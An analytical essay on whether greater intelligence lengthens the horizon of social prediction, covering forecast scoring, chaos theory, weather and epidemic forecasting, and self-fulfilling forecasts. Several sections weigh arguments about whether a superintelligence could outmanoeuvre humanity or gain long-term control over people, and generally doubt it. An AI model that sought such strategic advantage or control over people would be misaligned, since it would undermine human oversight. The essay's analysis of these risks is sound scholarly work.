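# Whether greater intelligence extends the horizon of social prediction

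## What a prediction horizon is and what could limit it

Forecasts of elections, wars, prices and other social outcomes generally get worse the further ahead they look. The prediction horizon is the point at which they become no more accurate than estimates based only on how often such things have happened before. Writers disagree about what sets it. Society may be inherently unpredictable beyond a certain range, so that no forecaster could see further. Or present forecasters may be poor at the job, and a more capable person or AI system would see further.

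In the last days before the US midterm elections of 3 November 2026, it was easy to predict that the Democrats would win the House of Representatives. Morris (2026), in *FiftyPlusOne first among forecasters in calling 2026 U.S. House election*, collected the final probabilities of forecasters and betting markets, which ranged from 84 to 98 percent for the Democrats, who won. Predicting the result a week earlier would have been only slightly harder. Jennings, Lewis-Beck and Wlezien, in *Election Forecasting*, compared more than 26,000 polls from 338 elections in 44 countries with the results, and found that polls taken six days before an election were already about as accurate as those taken the day before.

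Election forecasts lose much more accuracy when they are made a year ahead. Lewis-Beck (2023), in *The latest poll showing Trump leading Biden is too far out*, argues that forecasters can learn "next to nothing" about who will win a US presidential race from national polls taken 300 days or more before the vote. In November 2025, a forecaster of the 2026 House election could also consider that the president's party usually loses seats at midterms and that the president was a Republican. To use that pattern ten years ahead, in November 2016, a forecaster would have had to foresee that Donald Trump, just elected, would lose office in 2020 and regain it in 2024. Otherwise, the forecaster had only the historical record, in which the Democrats had won the House in 22 of the 32 elections from 1954 to 2016.

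### Measuring how far a forecast reaches

That record gives a **base rate** of 69 percent. A base rate is how often an outcome of this kind has happened in the past, and using it as a forecast takes no skill. It depends on the period chosen. From 1994, when the Democrats lost a majority they had held for forty years, to 2016, they won only 2 of 12 elections, or 17 percent. A mediocre forecaster can look very skilled when compared with a badly chosen base rate.

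The usual measure of accuracy is the **Brier score**, the mean squared difference between the stated probabilities and the outcomes, where an outcome is 1 if the event happens and 0 if it does not. Lower scores are better. A forecast of 90 percent scores (0.9 − 1)² = 0.01 if the event happens and 0.81 if it does not, while a forecast of 50 percent always scores 0.25. Nate Silver's final forecast for 2026 gave the Democrats an 82 percent chance of winning the Senate, and it scored 0.032 because they won. The ten-year-old base rates for the House would have scored 0.10 or 0.69, depending on the period.

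However, one event is weak evidence of forecasting skill. When all the forecasters favor the outcome that occurs, the one who gave it the highest probability gets the best score, whether or not that confidence was justified. Morris ranked his own forecast first for the House, and it came first because its probability was the highest. Grimmer, Knox and Westwood conclude that claims of skill in election forecasting are not based on reliable data-driven evaluation.

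**Skill** is the improvement over the base rate, or over another stated benchmark, and it takes many events to show it. Suppose that 20 of 100 possible events happen. Someone who says 20 percent every time gets an average Brier score of 0.2 × 0.8 = 0.16. A forecaster who averages 0.12 on the same events has removed a quarter of that error. Tetlock, Karvetski and colleagues, in *Long-Range Subjective-Probability Forecasts of Slow-Motion Variables in World Politics*, use a standard decomposition that explains where such an improvement comes from:

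Brier score = calibration error + uncertainty − resolution

To compute it, one groups the forecasts by their stated probability. Calibration error is the mean squared gap between each stated probability and how often the events in that group happened. Resolution is the mean squared gap between those group frequencies and the overall base rate, so it measures how well the forecaster sorts likely events from unlikely ones. Uncertainty is the score from always forecasting the base rate, here 0.16. A forecaster therefore beats the base rate exactly when resolution exceeds calibration error. Someone who knows a little about the distant future will still score worse than the base rate if overconfidence makes their calibration error larger than their resolution.

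The **prediction horizon** is the furthest time ahead at which a forecast of a given quantity still beats the base rate. If our imaginary forecaster scores 0.08 at one month, 0.12 at one year and 0.16 at five years, against a base rate that scores 0.16 throughout, the horizon is just short of five years. It must be measured from the latest information the forecaster used. Hofman, Sharma and Watts point out in *Prediction and explanation in social systems* that researchers who watch a message spread online before predicting its final reach get much better results than those who predict beforehand, but that watching first changes the task from prediction to early detection.

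Another common measure, **AUC** (area under the curve), is the chance that a forecaster gave a higher probability to an event that happened than to one that did not. Random guessing scores 0.5. Suppose a forecaster gave 70 and 30 percent to two events that happened, and 40 and 10 percent to two that did not. Three of the four possible pairs are in the right order, so the AUC is 0.75. Dividing all four probabilities by ten raises the Brier score from 0.19 to 0.45 but does not change the AUC, which depends only on the ranking. The choice of measure can therefore determine whether predictions are judged accurate. Hofman and his co-authors reanalysed one set of Twitter data with one model and showed that a researcher using AUC on part of the data could call the predictions extremely accurate, while another, using the share of variance explained on all of it, would report that 60 percent remained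 unexplained.

Each social quantity has its own prediction horizon. Political Wire's *The Final Forecasts* (2026) quotes Silver's recollection that in August the Democrats were strong favourites for the House while the Senate was close to a tossup, although the voters and the date of the election were the same. Polls can also predict the winner correctly but miss the margin. Pew Research Center's *A First Look at Polling Performance in 2026* (2026) reports that polls on the eve of the House election correctly showed the Democrats ahead but missed the margin by 4.7 points, with a Democratic lead of nearly 9 points in the polls and a little less than 14 in the count. Accuracy also varies by type of election. According to Jennings and Wlezien, in *Election Polling Errors across Time and Space*, polls taken 200 days ahead miss a party's share by about 3.3 points in legislative elections and 5.9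 in presidential ones. Predictability varies even more outside politics. Hofman's group cites a study of 50,000 mobile phone users who, in any given hour, were in their most-visited place 70 percent of the time, and contrasts this with the financial crisis of 2008, which some writers think nobody could have predicted in any useful sense.

### Four sources of error

A forecast can fail because the forecaster has a wrong picture of the present. Pollsters face a particular form of this problem because, as Lewis-Beck notes, they are sampling the people who will vote, a population that does not yet exist. Jennings and Wlezien calculate that random sampling alone should produce an average error of 0.7 points in late polls across 16 countries, but the actual average was 1.8. In a close contest, the forecast depends on such errors. On election morning, Morris estimated that the Democrats would have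 54 Senate seats if the polls erred as they had in the 2018 and 2022 midterms, but only 50, short of a majority, if they erred as they had in recent presidential years.

A forecast can also be limited by a poor model, even when the data are good. Early poll leads tend to shrink, and a forecaster who knows by how much can discount them. Jennings and colleagues tried this on US presidential elections from 1952 to 2012. Raw polls did not reach their election-eve accuracy until 6 days before the vote, while a regression relating past polls to past results reached its own final accuracy 48 days before. Both methods used the same polls, so the six-week difference suggests a gain from better reasoning, but it somewhat overstates that gain. The two figures use different measures of error, and the regression is scored on the same elections it was fitted to. The regression also includes each party's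 usual share of the vote, so some of its long-range accuracy comes from that base rate.

Chance is a different kind of limit. Here it means whatever no obtainable observation would reveal in advance, whether or not the universe is deterministic. Hofman and his co-authors imagine two extreme worlds. In "skill world", the success of a book or a song depends almost wholly on some quality of its own, and anyone who could measure that quality could predict success nearly perfectly. In "luck world", quality hardly matters, and even a perfect predictor can do no better than guess that every item will have average success.

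Finally, the forecast may change the outcome, which economists and sociologists call reflexivity. A confident prediction of a landslide could keep the favored side's voters at home or frighten the other side's donors into giving more.

Better reasoning most directly improves the model. It can only partly make up for poor data. A pollster can correct a lopsided sample by weighting it, though Pew Research Center leaves open whether pollsters' weighting in 2026 allowed enough for the differences between that electorate and the one of 2024. Reasoning cannot recover a fact that nobody recorded. It can only get the odds right when the outcome depends on chance, and it helps with reflexivity to the extent that the forecaster can work out how people will respond to the forecast and allow for it in the published number. An **intrinsic limit** is a bound on accuracy that would remain even with the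 best possible model and reasoning, given the observations that anyone could obtain.

Intelligence in this sense is easily confused with other advantages, such as better information or more computing power. A campaign aide who has seen the candidate's medical file may forecast a withdrawal better than any outside analyst without being especially intelligent. More computing power allows more simulations of the same model, but they don't help if the model is wrong. To find out what intelligence contributes, we have to compare forecasters who have the same information and, as far as possible, the same computing power.

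### Sceptics, Meliorists and the case of AI

The psychologist Philip Tetlock, who has been scoring experts' political forecasts since the 1980s, named the two main positions Radical Sceptics and Meliorists. Radical Sceptics expect long-range forecasting skill to vanish quickly. They argue that noise compounds over time, that history depends on the accidental order of events, and that tiny initial differences grow into large ones. Meliorists expect experts to forecast better than laymen, or careful reasoners better than careless ones, while Radical Sceptics expect no difference.

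Moderate Meliorists accept that an unforeseen shock can defeat even the best forecaster, but they expect some things to be predictable, especially those that change slowly and for known reasons. Tetlock and colleagues compare the task to that of structural engineers, who cannot say when a house will slide down a hill but can estimate how the risk varies with the slope, the soil and the depth of the foundations. Which side looks right depends heavily on the question: asking who will be US president in 25 years favours the Sceptics, while asking whether Pakistan is more likely than Iceland to build nuclear weapons favours the Meliorists. Tetlock's team looked for questions between these extremes and tested both positions on forecasts that ran for up to 25 years.

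The dispute reached AI through arguments about what a superintelligence, a system far more capable than any human, could plan. In *AI will change the world, but won't take it over*, the computer scientists Barak and Edelman address the fear that such a system would outmanoeuvre humanity with strategies that run over years. They accept that AI will surpass people at many tasks but deny that this would give it an overwhelming advantage in long-term strategy. They argue that large systems of interacting people are chaotic, so greater analytic ability helps less the further ahead an agent plans. Past some finite horizon, in their view, even a very sophisticated agent does no better than simple rules of thumb. They consider a contest between two firms, one run entirely by AI and the other by a human chief executive with AI engineers and advisers, and doubt that the first would have a decisive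 edge.

As evidence, Barak and Edelman cite the scores of Swedish men on army entrance tests. Chief executives of firms with at least 250 employees scored about 0.85 standard deviations above the mean. Doctors scored higher, at 1.2, but the executives earned three times as much. Barak and Edelman take this as a sign that jobs with long horizons depend less on raw cognitive ability. The evidence is thin because pay reflects many things besides foresight, nobody scored the executives' forecasts, and the comparison stays within the human range. Their diagram of the horizon also puts "cognitive skill / compute / data" on a single axis, though these need to be considered separately.

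*Superintelligence Is Not Omniscience* (Heninger and Johnson, 2023) goes further and describes a ceiling on performance. A superior mind may have little room to excel at a task because it is trivial, like tic-tac-toe, or because it is so hard that nobody can do it well. The paper puts predicting a chaotic system in the second class, since errors grow exponentially. However, the statistics of such a system may stay predictable when its particular course does not, and the paper treats it as unsettled how much chaos in the brain affects what people do. The ceiling is therefore firm only for systems shown to be chaotic, and remains a conjecture for society. Some social quantities also don't stay within fixed bounds as the weather does. Output and technical knowledge have grown for generations, and a planner who understood that growth better than its rivals could profit from it without being able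 to predict elections.

### Telling a limit from a lack of skill

Hofman and his co-authors point out that weak data, weak models and a truly unpredictable phenomenon can all produce the same poor score, so the score alone doesn't show why a forecast failed. They add that, outside some special cases, nobody knows how to calculate the best possible score. Three kinds of observation can still help identify the cause.

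One test for an intrinsic limit is whether good and poor forecasters converge as the horizon grows. Beyond such a limit, even good forecasters can't improve on the base rate, so all sensible forecasters end up predicting it. If good forecasters still beat the base rate at ten years, the limit is more than ten years out. Convergence is weaker evidence, because forecasters may all be missing the same information. Fisher (2026), in *US midterms 2026*, notes that the forecasters and the betting markets all drew, directly or indirectly, on opinion polls and their past errors, so a fault in the polls would have misled them together. Both groups also need to be compared with the base rate. Poor forecasters often do worse than the base rate because they are overconfident, so a gap between the groups may persist even when neither knows anything.

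Rerunning the process gives more direct evidence. If the same song becomes a hit with one audience and fails with a similar one, no study of the song could have predicted which audience would make it a hit. The spread of outcomes across reruns limits the accuracy of any forecaster who knows only what the runs had in common. Someone who also knew who was in each audience might do better, so the limit depends on what the forecaster has observed. Nobody can rerun a national election, so experimenters have had to work with smaller social processes.

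Finally, it would suggest a limit if more capable forecasters improved less at longer horizons. Weather forecasting shows this pattern. Heninger and Johnson report that simulations of the atmosphere have improved steadily at a range of a few days, but beyond about ten days they do worse than a guess from the historical climate. The equivalent for AI would be successive systems improving at one month but not at two years. Equal gains at both would suggest that forecasters had been predicting less well than they could. ForecastBench, a public benchmark of questions whose answers nobody yet knows, allows some of these comparisons. But newer systems usually have fresher data and more computing power as well as better reasoning, and a comparison in which all three vary cannot show which of them changed the horizon.

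## How small errors grow: the argument from chaos

Barak and Edelman rely on chaos to argue that analytic ability helps less the further ahead an agent plans, and the ceiling that Heninger and Johnson describe rests on it too. A system is chaotic when two nearly identical starting states drift apart exponentially, with the gap between them doubling at a roughly steady rate. The laws of such a system may contain no randomness, but nobody knows its starting state exactly, and a forecaster's small error about that state grows until it overwhelms the forecast.

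### The horizon formula

Call d the error in the forecaster's picture of the present, half a degree of temperature, say. In a chaotic system it grows on average as

error after time t = d · exp(λt)

where λ is the **error growth rate**, which chaos theorists call the Lyapunov exponent. A forecast loses its value once the error reaches some tolerance, which for a prediction horizon is the error of a base-rate forecast. Setting the two equal and solving for t gives

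horizon = (1/λ) · ln(tolerance / d)

The forecast horizon grows only with the logarithm of the data's accuracy. Cutting the starting error by a factor of k lengthens the horizon by ln(k)/λ, however long it already was. If errors double every five days, halving the starting error adds five days. Cutting it by a factor of a thousand adds about ten doubling times, or 50 days. Adding another 50 days would require cutting the original error by a factor of a million.

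*Limits of the Technological Singularity* (2020), a conference paper on what superintelligent machines could foresee, illustrates how small errors grow with a simple chaotic rule that squares the current number and subtracts 1.9 once a second. With a starting error of one ten-billionth, the forecast fails after 49 seconds. Making that error a million times smaller delays the failure to 74 seconds. The 25-second gain implies that the error doubles every 1.25 seconds. At that rate, making the original error 10²⁵ times smaller should extend the horizon to about 153 seconds. The paper's simulation gave 154 seconds, 3.14 times the original 49.

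A forecaster who only observes can't change λ, because it is a property of the system. Better reasoning can reduce d by letting the forecaster infer more about the present from the same observations. It can also improve the model. A slightly wrong model adds a little error at every moment, and this error grows like the rest, so it has the same effect as a somewhat larger d (d + ε/λ, if the model adds error at a steady rate ε). Better modelling therefore extends the horizon only logarithmically, as better instruments do. These gains still matter a good deal to anyone who starts with a short horizon. If errors double every five days, halving the error extends a five-day horizon to ten days, but a 50-day horizon to only 55.

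### Twelve bounces of a pinball

AI Impacts, the research group that published Heninger and Johnson's essay, applies the formula to a simplified game of pinball. Three disks, each with a radius of 2 cm, stand in a triangle at least 5 cm apart on a flat, frictionless board. The ball bounces off them without losing speed, and the player tries to keep it among the disks as long as possible.

Two balls travel on parallel paths a tiny distance d apart. They hit the first disk at slightly different points, where its curved surface faces in slightly different directions. These directions differ by an angle of at least d/R, where R is the disk's radius. Reflection doubles the difference, so the balls leave at an angle of at least 2d/R to each other. With a radius of 2 cm, the gap grows to at least 2 × 5/2 = 5 times d over the 5 cm to the next disk. Each further bounce multiplies the gap by at least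 five again.

If the gap between the two balls starts at 10⁻¹⁰ metres, about the width of an atom, twelve bounces multiply it by 5¹², or about 244 million, to 2.4 cm. That is more than the radius of a disk, so if one ball hits a disk in the centre, the other misses it. A cleverer player cannot extend the forecast much by measuring the ball's position more precisely. At this scale, Heisenberg's uncertainty principle means that doing so makes the ball's velocity less certain, which spoils the forecast after a similar number of bounces.

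By the same arithmetic, a player who could place the ball to within a tenth of a millimetre would control about three bounces, and would have to be a million times more precise to reach the ceiling of twelve. AI Impacts accepts that a superintelligence with finer cameras and better machining might beat people at predicting the ball after eight bounces, but its advantage would end soon afterwards.

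### Lorenz's finite limit

Without quantum mechanics, more precision would always let us predict one more bounce. Edward Lorenz, the MIT meteorologist whose 1963 equations became the standard example of chaos, proposed in 1969 that the atmosphere is less predictable than that. In *The real butterfly effect and maggoty apples*, the Oxford physicist Palmer (2024) explains Lorenz's proposal with a worked example.

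Weather models divide the atmosphere into boxes, about 10 km wide in the best global models, and treat the air inside each box as uniform. Suppose that the observations are perfect and that the forecast still fails after seven days because of what happens inside the boxes. A bigger computer allows boxes half as wide. But errors in small eddies grow faster than errors in large ones. If they double twice as fast at the newly resolved scale, the smaller boxes buy only 3.5 more days. The next halving buys 1.75 days, and so on:

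7 × (1 + 1/2 + 1/4 + 1/8 + …) = 14 days

Infinitely many halvings only double the original range. The total depends on how quickly the gains shrink. If each halving added nine-tenths as much as the one before, the total would be 70 days, and if the gains did not shrink at all, there would be no limit.

Lorenz (1975), in *Climatic Predictability*, gave rough estimates of how fast errors grow in weather forecasts. Errors in the smallest motions of the air reach their full size within a fraction of a day. After about a day they have caused errors of about one degree and one metre per second in the large weather systems, and these double every three days, as if they had been there from the start. He concluded that forecasts of day-to-day weather have an absolute limit of a few weeks.

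Nobody has proved that the limit exists. According to Palmer, the question is related to an unsolved Millennium Prize problem in mathematics about the equations of fluid flow. Lorenz's 1969 model has also drawn criticism. *A generalization of Lorenz's model for the predictability of flows* notes that the model rests on an equation for two-dimensional flow, and that researchers accept his theory more widely than the model behind it.

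### What weather forecasting has shown

*Exploring the Origin of the Two-Week Predictability Limit* traces the familiar two-week limit on weather forecasts to a 1960s computer model in which errors doubled every five days, and does not rule out forecasts beyond it. Lorenz (1982) thought that ten-day forecasts could become as good as the seven-day forecasts of the time. Heninger and Johnson point out that the improvement since then looks linear. They guess that this is because computing power has grown exponentially while the problem has become exponentially harder, as we would expect from the horizon formula.

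Vonich and Hakim (2025), in *Atmospheric Predictability Beyond 30 Days with Machine Learning*, cite an estimate that starting data ten times better than today's would extend forecasts for the middle latitudes to about 15 days. If the present range is roughly ten days, as Heninger and Johnson say, the gain would be about five days. The simple formula, with errors doubling every three days, predicts a gain of about ten. The smaller gain is consistent with Lorenz's view that errors at smaller scales grow faster, but the comparison is rough because the two ranges may use different definitions of a useful forecast.

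Vonich and Hakim used GraphCast, Google's machine-learning weather model, to look for starting states that would produce good forecasts well beyond two weeks. For each starting time in 2020, they took a standard reconstruction of the atmosphere, ran the model forward, compared the result with what the weather had done, and adjusted the starting state to reduce the difference. They repeated this many times while lengthening the forecast period, up to 14 days for 732 starting times and up to 32 days for a subset of 61. At ten days, the adjusted forecasts had 86 percent less error on average, and all 732 had at least 77 percent less. In the subset, forecasts of large-scale pressure patterns kept useful skill for 27.5 days and detectable skill for 33. The adjustments were no larger than the usual errors in estimates of the state of the atmosphere.

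The method cannot yet be used for forecasting, because it needs the following weeks' weather to find the starting state, and Vonich and Hakim have no way of finding that state in real time. They also fed the adjusted states into a second model, Pangu-Weather, where the error at four days fell by 21 percent, compared with 62 percent in GraphCast. Much of the adjustment therefore seems to compensate for GraphCast's faults. Voosen (2025), in *30 day forecast*, a news report in *Science*, relays a similar warning from outside experts that the adjusted states may not match the true atmosphere.

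The precision the method required is another reason for caution. Beyond 14 days, the adjustments became too small for 32-bit arithmetic, which carries about seven significant digits, so Vonich and Hakim had to switch to 64-bit. If a month-long forecast depends on the eighth digit of a temperature, no network of thermometers will ever measure precisely enough to make one possible.

Machine-learning models may also make the atmosphere look more predictable than it is. Palmer describes an experiment by the atmospheric scientists Tobias Selz and George Craig, who ran pairs of forecasts from almost identical states, with the initial difference a thousand times smaller than usual. In physics-based models the smallest errors grew rapidly and spread to larger scales, as Lorenz had argued, but in Pangu-Weather they did not. Vonich and Hakim reply that their own forecasts tracked the real atmosphere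 for a month, not a copy of the model, and suggest that small-scale errors may hardly disturb the large patterns. Their reply is less convincing because the forecasts were fitted to the weather they tracked. A chaotic model responds strongly to tiny changes at the start, so adjusting millions of starting values gives a great deal of freedom to steer it towards a known outcome.

Even if Vonich and Hakim are right about the atmosphere, their longer horizon came entirely from giving the same model, GraphCast, a better starting state. A more intelligent forecaster would benefit only if she could work out that starting state from the observations available when she made the forecast.

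### Does chaos cap a superintelligence?

Heninger and Johnson use this mathematics to argue against Laplace's 1814 idea that nothing would be uncertain to an intellect that knew every force and the position of every body. They argue that real knowledge is always approximate, because instruments have finite precision, theories are known to hold only where someone has tested them, and quantum effects limit precision in a way that no engineering can overcome. In a chaotic system, approximate knowledge of the present does not give even approximate knowledge of the distant future. Because planning depends on prediction, they conclude that intelligence brings diminishing returns in chaotic systems. If parts of human behaviour are chaotic, they add, a superintelligence would find it harder to gain precise, long-term control over a person.

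An argument from chaos for a low ceiling on prediction may also rule out planning that people already do. People live in the same chaotic world, with limited instruments and patience, and they still build dams and run pension funds. The formula doesn't imply that the human level is the limit. To establish a low ceiling, one would have to show that people have already found most of the regularities that exist. Heninger and Johnson don't claim this, and they accept that many tasks leave ample room above human performance.

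AI Impacts considers the same objection in its pinball essay, since some people are obviously much better at pinball than others. It answers that professionals keep the ball away from the chaotic part of the board. They catch it on a flipper, aim it at a ramp that scores well and returns it to the flipper, and repeat. This is a fair account of skill in a chaotic world, but it gives little support to the idea of a low ceiling. A more capable planner might find more of the ramps, or keep correcting events as they unfold, which requires only a series of short forecasts.

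Another reply builds on Heninger and Johnson's concession that the statistics of a chaotic system may stay predictable. For example, the number in the squaring rule always lies between −2 and 2, and one can know this without measuring the starting value well. However, a forecast based on statistics that never change is just the base rate, so it doesn't extend the prediction horizon as defined here. Long-range skill requires statistics that change for a reason the forecaster can foresee. Lorenz gave sea surface temperature as a possible example, because it changes more slowly than the weather. A forecaster who knows that the sea will be unusually warm can average over the kinds of weather that go with a warm sea, and may then beat the base rate for a whole season without predicting the weather on any single day. Age structure and public debt might play the same role in society. Heninger and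 Johnson caution that this approach doesn't always work, because the statistics of some chaotic systems themselves drift unpredictably or depend on how the system started.

Lorenz also distinguished forecasts of what the climate will be from forecasts of how it would respond to a given change, such as a doubling of carbon dioxide. The second kind doesn't require knowing whether or when the doubling will happen. Much planning uses forecasts of this second kind. A finance minister choosing between two taxes needs to know how their effects would differ, but often doesn't need a forecast of the economy ten years ahead.

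Forecasters may also be well short of whatever limit chaos sets. Orrell (2002), in *Role of the metric in forecast error growth*, reports that whether chaos or faulty models seemed to cause most of the error in weather forecasts depended on how the error was measured. When it was measured by the height of a pressure surface, a common choice, errors could double in a day and a half or less, as chaos would suggest. When it was measured in total energy, most of the error came from faults in the models. Weather models have changed in the more than twenty years since, but social scientists' models are far cruder than even those earlier weather models, so it would be odd if chaos were already their main problem.

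A small lead in prediction can also give a large advantage. *Limits of the Technological Singularity* concludes that superintelligent machines might predict only marginally better than people, but grants that a machine that foresaw the stock market five seconds before its rivals could dominate trading. It also grants that a chess player who found a better move only 5 percent of the time, and never a worse one, would win 60 to 70 percent of games. Even a firm cap on the horizon therefore doesn't settle whether a superintelligence would have a decisive advantage, the question that worried Barak and Edelman.

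### From the atmosphere to society

This argument applies to elections and wars only if society is also chaotic, and even then the limit on prediction depends on how fast errors grow. *Limits of the Technological Singularity* simply lists economics and stock market models among chaotic systems, and ends by suggesting that accurate forecasts of human events beyond a few minutes, hours or days may be impossible in theory. As a general claim this is wrong, because election polls are informative weeks before a vote.

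Galla and Farmer (2011), in *Complex dynamics in learning complicated games*, offer better evidence. They simulated two players who play the same game repeatedly. They gave each player 50 possible moves and drew the payoffs at random, then held them fixed. After each round, both players shift towards the moves that would have earned the highest payoffs against the other's recent play. Experimental economists have found that learning rules of this kind describe real players reasonably well. Nothing in the simulation is random once the payoffs are set, so Galla and Farmer could calculate its Lyapunov exponents directly.

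The players' behaviour depended mostly on how far their interests were opposed and how long their memories were. Their strategies usually settled down when one player's gain was the other's loss and both forgot quickly, but typically never did when the payoffs were unrelated and memories were long. In much of this second range, the strategies were chaotic. A player could favour a move for a while and later play it with a probability as low as 10⁻⁷². The payoffs fluctuated in bursts separated by quiet spells, much as prices do in financial markets.

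Galla and Farmer also distinguish kinds of chaos by whether a clever observer could exploit them. If the players' strategies vary in only a few dimensions, she can search the record for earlier moments that resemble the present and see what came next. In many dimensions, no realistic record is long enough to contain a close match. They conjecture that this makes some games unlearnable by any method that works from past data. If society contains such games, a superintelligence studying the history of play would do no better than anyone else. But the conjecture covers only forecasters who learn from the record. Someone who knew the payoffs and the players' learning rule could simulate the game, and would face only the ordinary logarithmic horizon.

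It is hard to tell how much of society resembles these games. Galla and Farmer compared their settings with laboratory experiments and found that real people may well learn near or inside the chaotic range, but most of those experiments used games with few moves. Sanders, Galla and Farmer extended the analysis to larger groups in *The prevalence of chaotic dynamics in games with many players* (2016), and found that the range of settings in which learning settles down shrinks to nothing as the number of players grows. They suggest that chaos may be the norm in complicated games with many players. But the payoffs in these games were random too, so the games had nothing like the laws, contracts and habits that exist partly to make other people's behaviour predictable.

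The results also do not show how many days errors take to grow, because the simulations measure growth per round of learning. Galla and Farmer remark that learning in financial markets takes years. If so, the chaos would also take years to develop and might not affect a forecast for next month. Chaos in individual strategies also does not imply chaos in the totals that forecasters usually care about, just as unpredictable daily weather does not make July's average temperature unpredictable.

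Epidemics are a social process in which researchers can see forecast errors grow in real data. Castro, Ares and colleagues (2020), in *Predictability*, studied the first wave of Covid-19 in Spain. Their model follows people as they pass from susceptible to infected and then to recovered or dead, and includes a group whom the lockdown protects from infection. They fitted it to the official figures up to 29 March 2020. The model matched those figures well, but the 95 percent range of its forecasts ran from a flattening curve to continued exponential growth. It gave a 26 percent chance that the lockdown would bring the epidemic to a peak at all. The peak came around 18 April. Forecasts made after the peak looked more precise, but they diverged from the actual numbers within about two weeks, and their estimates of when the outbreak would end spanned some three months.

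Castro and colleagues state that epidemics are not chaotic. The errors grow exponentially because the epidemic does, and because nobody knows its growth rate exactly. This makes a large difference to what better forecasting can achieve. Suppose that cases grow at a constant rate and that the forecaster's estimate of the rate is wrong by an amount e. After time t her forecast is wrong by a factor of exp(e·t), so

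horizon = ln(tolerated factor) / e

In an epidemic, the forecast horizon is inversely proportional to the error in the estimated growth rate. If the estimate is wrong by 2 percentage points a day, the forecast is off by a factor of two after 35 days. Halving that error doubles the horizon to 70 days, whereas in a chaotic system it would add only a fixed amount of time. Better data and better reasoning therefore extend the horizon much more in an epidemic, and other social quantities that compound, such as debt and output, may resemble epidemics more than pinball.

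Castro and colleagues are more pessimistic. They fitted their model to error-free data that the model itself had generated, and the forecasts still diverged when the fit used only the growing phase. Adding more data did not always reduce the spread. The test is less conclusive than it looks, because perfect data from a known model should in principle determine its few unknown rates. Some of the spread probably comes from the fitting method, which allows for noise.

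A harder problem is that the growth rate depends on what people do. Spain was close to the threshold between slowing the epidemic with its lockdown and stopping it, so a small change in behaviour could decide the outcome. The forecast based on the data of 29 March assumed that the lockdown would not change. On 30 March the government closed all non-essential businesses, and Castro and colleagues think this may have helped bring about the peak.

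## When a forecast changes what it forecasts: the theory

Suppose a minister reads a forecast that hospitals will be overwhelmed and closes all non-essential businesses, and the hospitals then cope. The forecast failed because she believed it. The atmosphere, however chaotic, doesn't react to weather forecasts. Some writers have taken people's reactions to forecasts for an intrinsic limit on predicting society, but others have proved that a published forecast can sometimes come true despite them.

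### Self-fulfilling and self-defeating forecasts

In *The Self-Fulfilling Prophecy*, the sociologist Merton (1948) describes an imaginary bank run in 1932. The Last National Bank is sound, but a rumour spreads that it is insolvent. Depositors queue to withdraw their savings, the queues alarm other depositors, and within two days the bank is ruined. Merton calls this a **self-fulfilling prophecy**, a false belief that leads people to behave in a way that makes it true. He adds that wars can start this way, when two countries each believe war is inevitable and arm against each other. A **self-defeating** forecast, like the one the minister read, leads people to behave in a way that makes the forecast false. Merton mentions this kind only in a footnote, where he calls it the "suicidal prophecy".

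Self-fulfilling and self-defeating forecasts both distort the measurement of skill. Anyone who gave the bank a 99 percent chance of failing would get an almost perfect Brier score, even though the bank would have survived for years without the rumour. The epidemiologist whose warning saved the hospitals would get a terrible score because what she predicted didn't happen. A record of published forecasts therefore reflects the forecaster's influence as well as her foresight. Separating the two is hard because nobody sees what would have happened without the forecast, except in experiments such as those that show people false popularity rankings.

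Keeping a forecast private usually avoids the problem, but not always. The philosopher Scriven (1965), in *An Essential Unpredictability in Human Behavior*, imagines an insurer who turns down a driver's application for collision cover after reading his accident record. The driver can infer the prediction without being told, and may start to drive more carefully. Acting on a forecast can also change the outcome directly. Perdomo, Zrnic and colleagues (2020), in *Performative Prediction*, give the example of a bank that expects a borrower to default and so charges her a higher interest rate, which makes default more likely.

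### Publishing a number that comes true

In his 1928 thesis, the economist Oskar Morgenstern argued that accurate economic forecasts are generally impossible, because people can react to a published forecast in ways that make it wrong. Perdomo (2025), in *Revisiting the Predictability of Performative, Social Events*, starts his history of the question with this claim. A forecaster could correct the forecast for the public's reaction, but people would react to the corrected forecast too, which would call for another correction, apparently without end.

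Grunberg and Modigliani (1954), in *The Predictability of Social Events*, and Herbert Simon, in a paper on election polls from the same year, showed that there can be a number that needs no further correction. Suppose that a candidate would win 52 percent of the vote if nobody published a forecast. Some voters like to back a winner, so a published forecast of P percent moves her share by 0.2 times its distance from 50:

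actual share = 52 + 0.2 · (P − 50)

If the forecaster publishes 52, she gets 52.4 and he is wrong. If he publishes 52.4, she gets 52.48. To find a forecast that will come true, he sets the actual share equal to P and solves the equation, which gives 52.5. A forecast that is correct once its own effect is included is called a **fixed point**. If voters sympathised with the underdog instead, the 0.2 would become −0.2 and the fixed point would be about 51.7.

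A fixed point exists whenever the outcome stays within fixed bounds and responds continuously to the forecast, meaning that a tiny change in the forecast never makes the outcome jump. For a single vote share, a forecast of 0 percent can't be too high and a forecast of 100 percent can't be too low. So as the forecast rises from 0 to 100, its error (the forecast minus the outcome) goes from zero or below to zero or above. Because the error changes without jumps, it must be zero somewhere on the way. Both of the 1954 papers used a theorem by the mathematician L. E. J. Brouwer that extends this result to several quantities at once.

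According to *A reconsideration of the theory of social predictions* (Palacio-Vera, 2023), Grunberg and Modigliani concluded that the main difficulty in predicting society is getting the private forecast right. The election example supports this conclusion. Suppose the forecaster knows how voters respond to a forecast but wrongly believes that the candidate would get 53 percent without one. He publishes 53.75 percent and she gets 52.75. His error is one point, the same as if he had kept his forecast private. So publication need not shorten the prediction horizon if the forecaster knows how people will respond.

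Palacio-Vera objects that this requires a forecaster to know a lot. People's response depends on how many of them believe the forecast, and a forecaster may never find the fixed point even though it exists. Jordan (1980), in *On the predictability of economic events*, extended Grunberg and Modigliani's work to a model of a whole economy with uncertainty. He found that in this model a statistically correct public forecast may not exist unless it uses only a very narrow class of data.

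There can also be more than one fixed point. If the bandwagon effect in the example were 1.5 instead of 0.2, three forecasts would come true: 46 percent, 0 percent and 100 percent. A trusted forecaster could then choose who wins and be proved right. Palacio-Vera finds something similar in a model with two kinds of people. "Trackers" do what they expect others to do, as in a bank run, and "hermits" do the opposite, like drivers trying to avoid a traffic jam. If everyone is a tracker and believes the forecaster, a correct public forecast is possible even when a correct private one is not. The forecaster then succeeds through authority, not foresight. With enough hermits, a correct public forecast is possible if a correct private one is. In this model the forecaster doesn't need to know how many people believe him, because people revise their expectations after each error.

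### When the response jumps

Scriven points out that the 1954 result fails if the response is discontinuous, and he thinks this is plausible in elections. Suppose a candidate would win with 53 percent of the vote, but 5 percent of the electorate are supporters who will switch to her opponent if a forecast shows her winning. She gets 48 percent if the published forecast is above 50 percent and 53 percent otherwise, so no published forecast can be correct. If only 2 percent would switch, a forecast of 51 percent would be correct.

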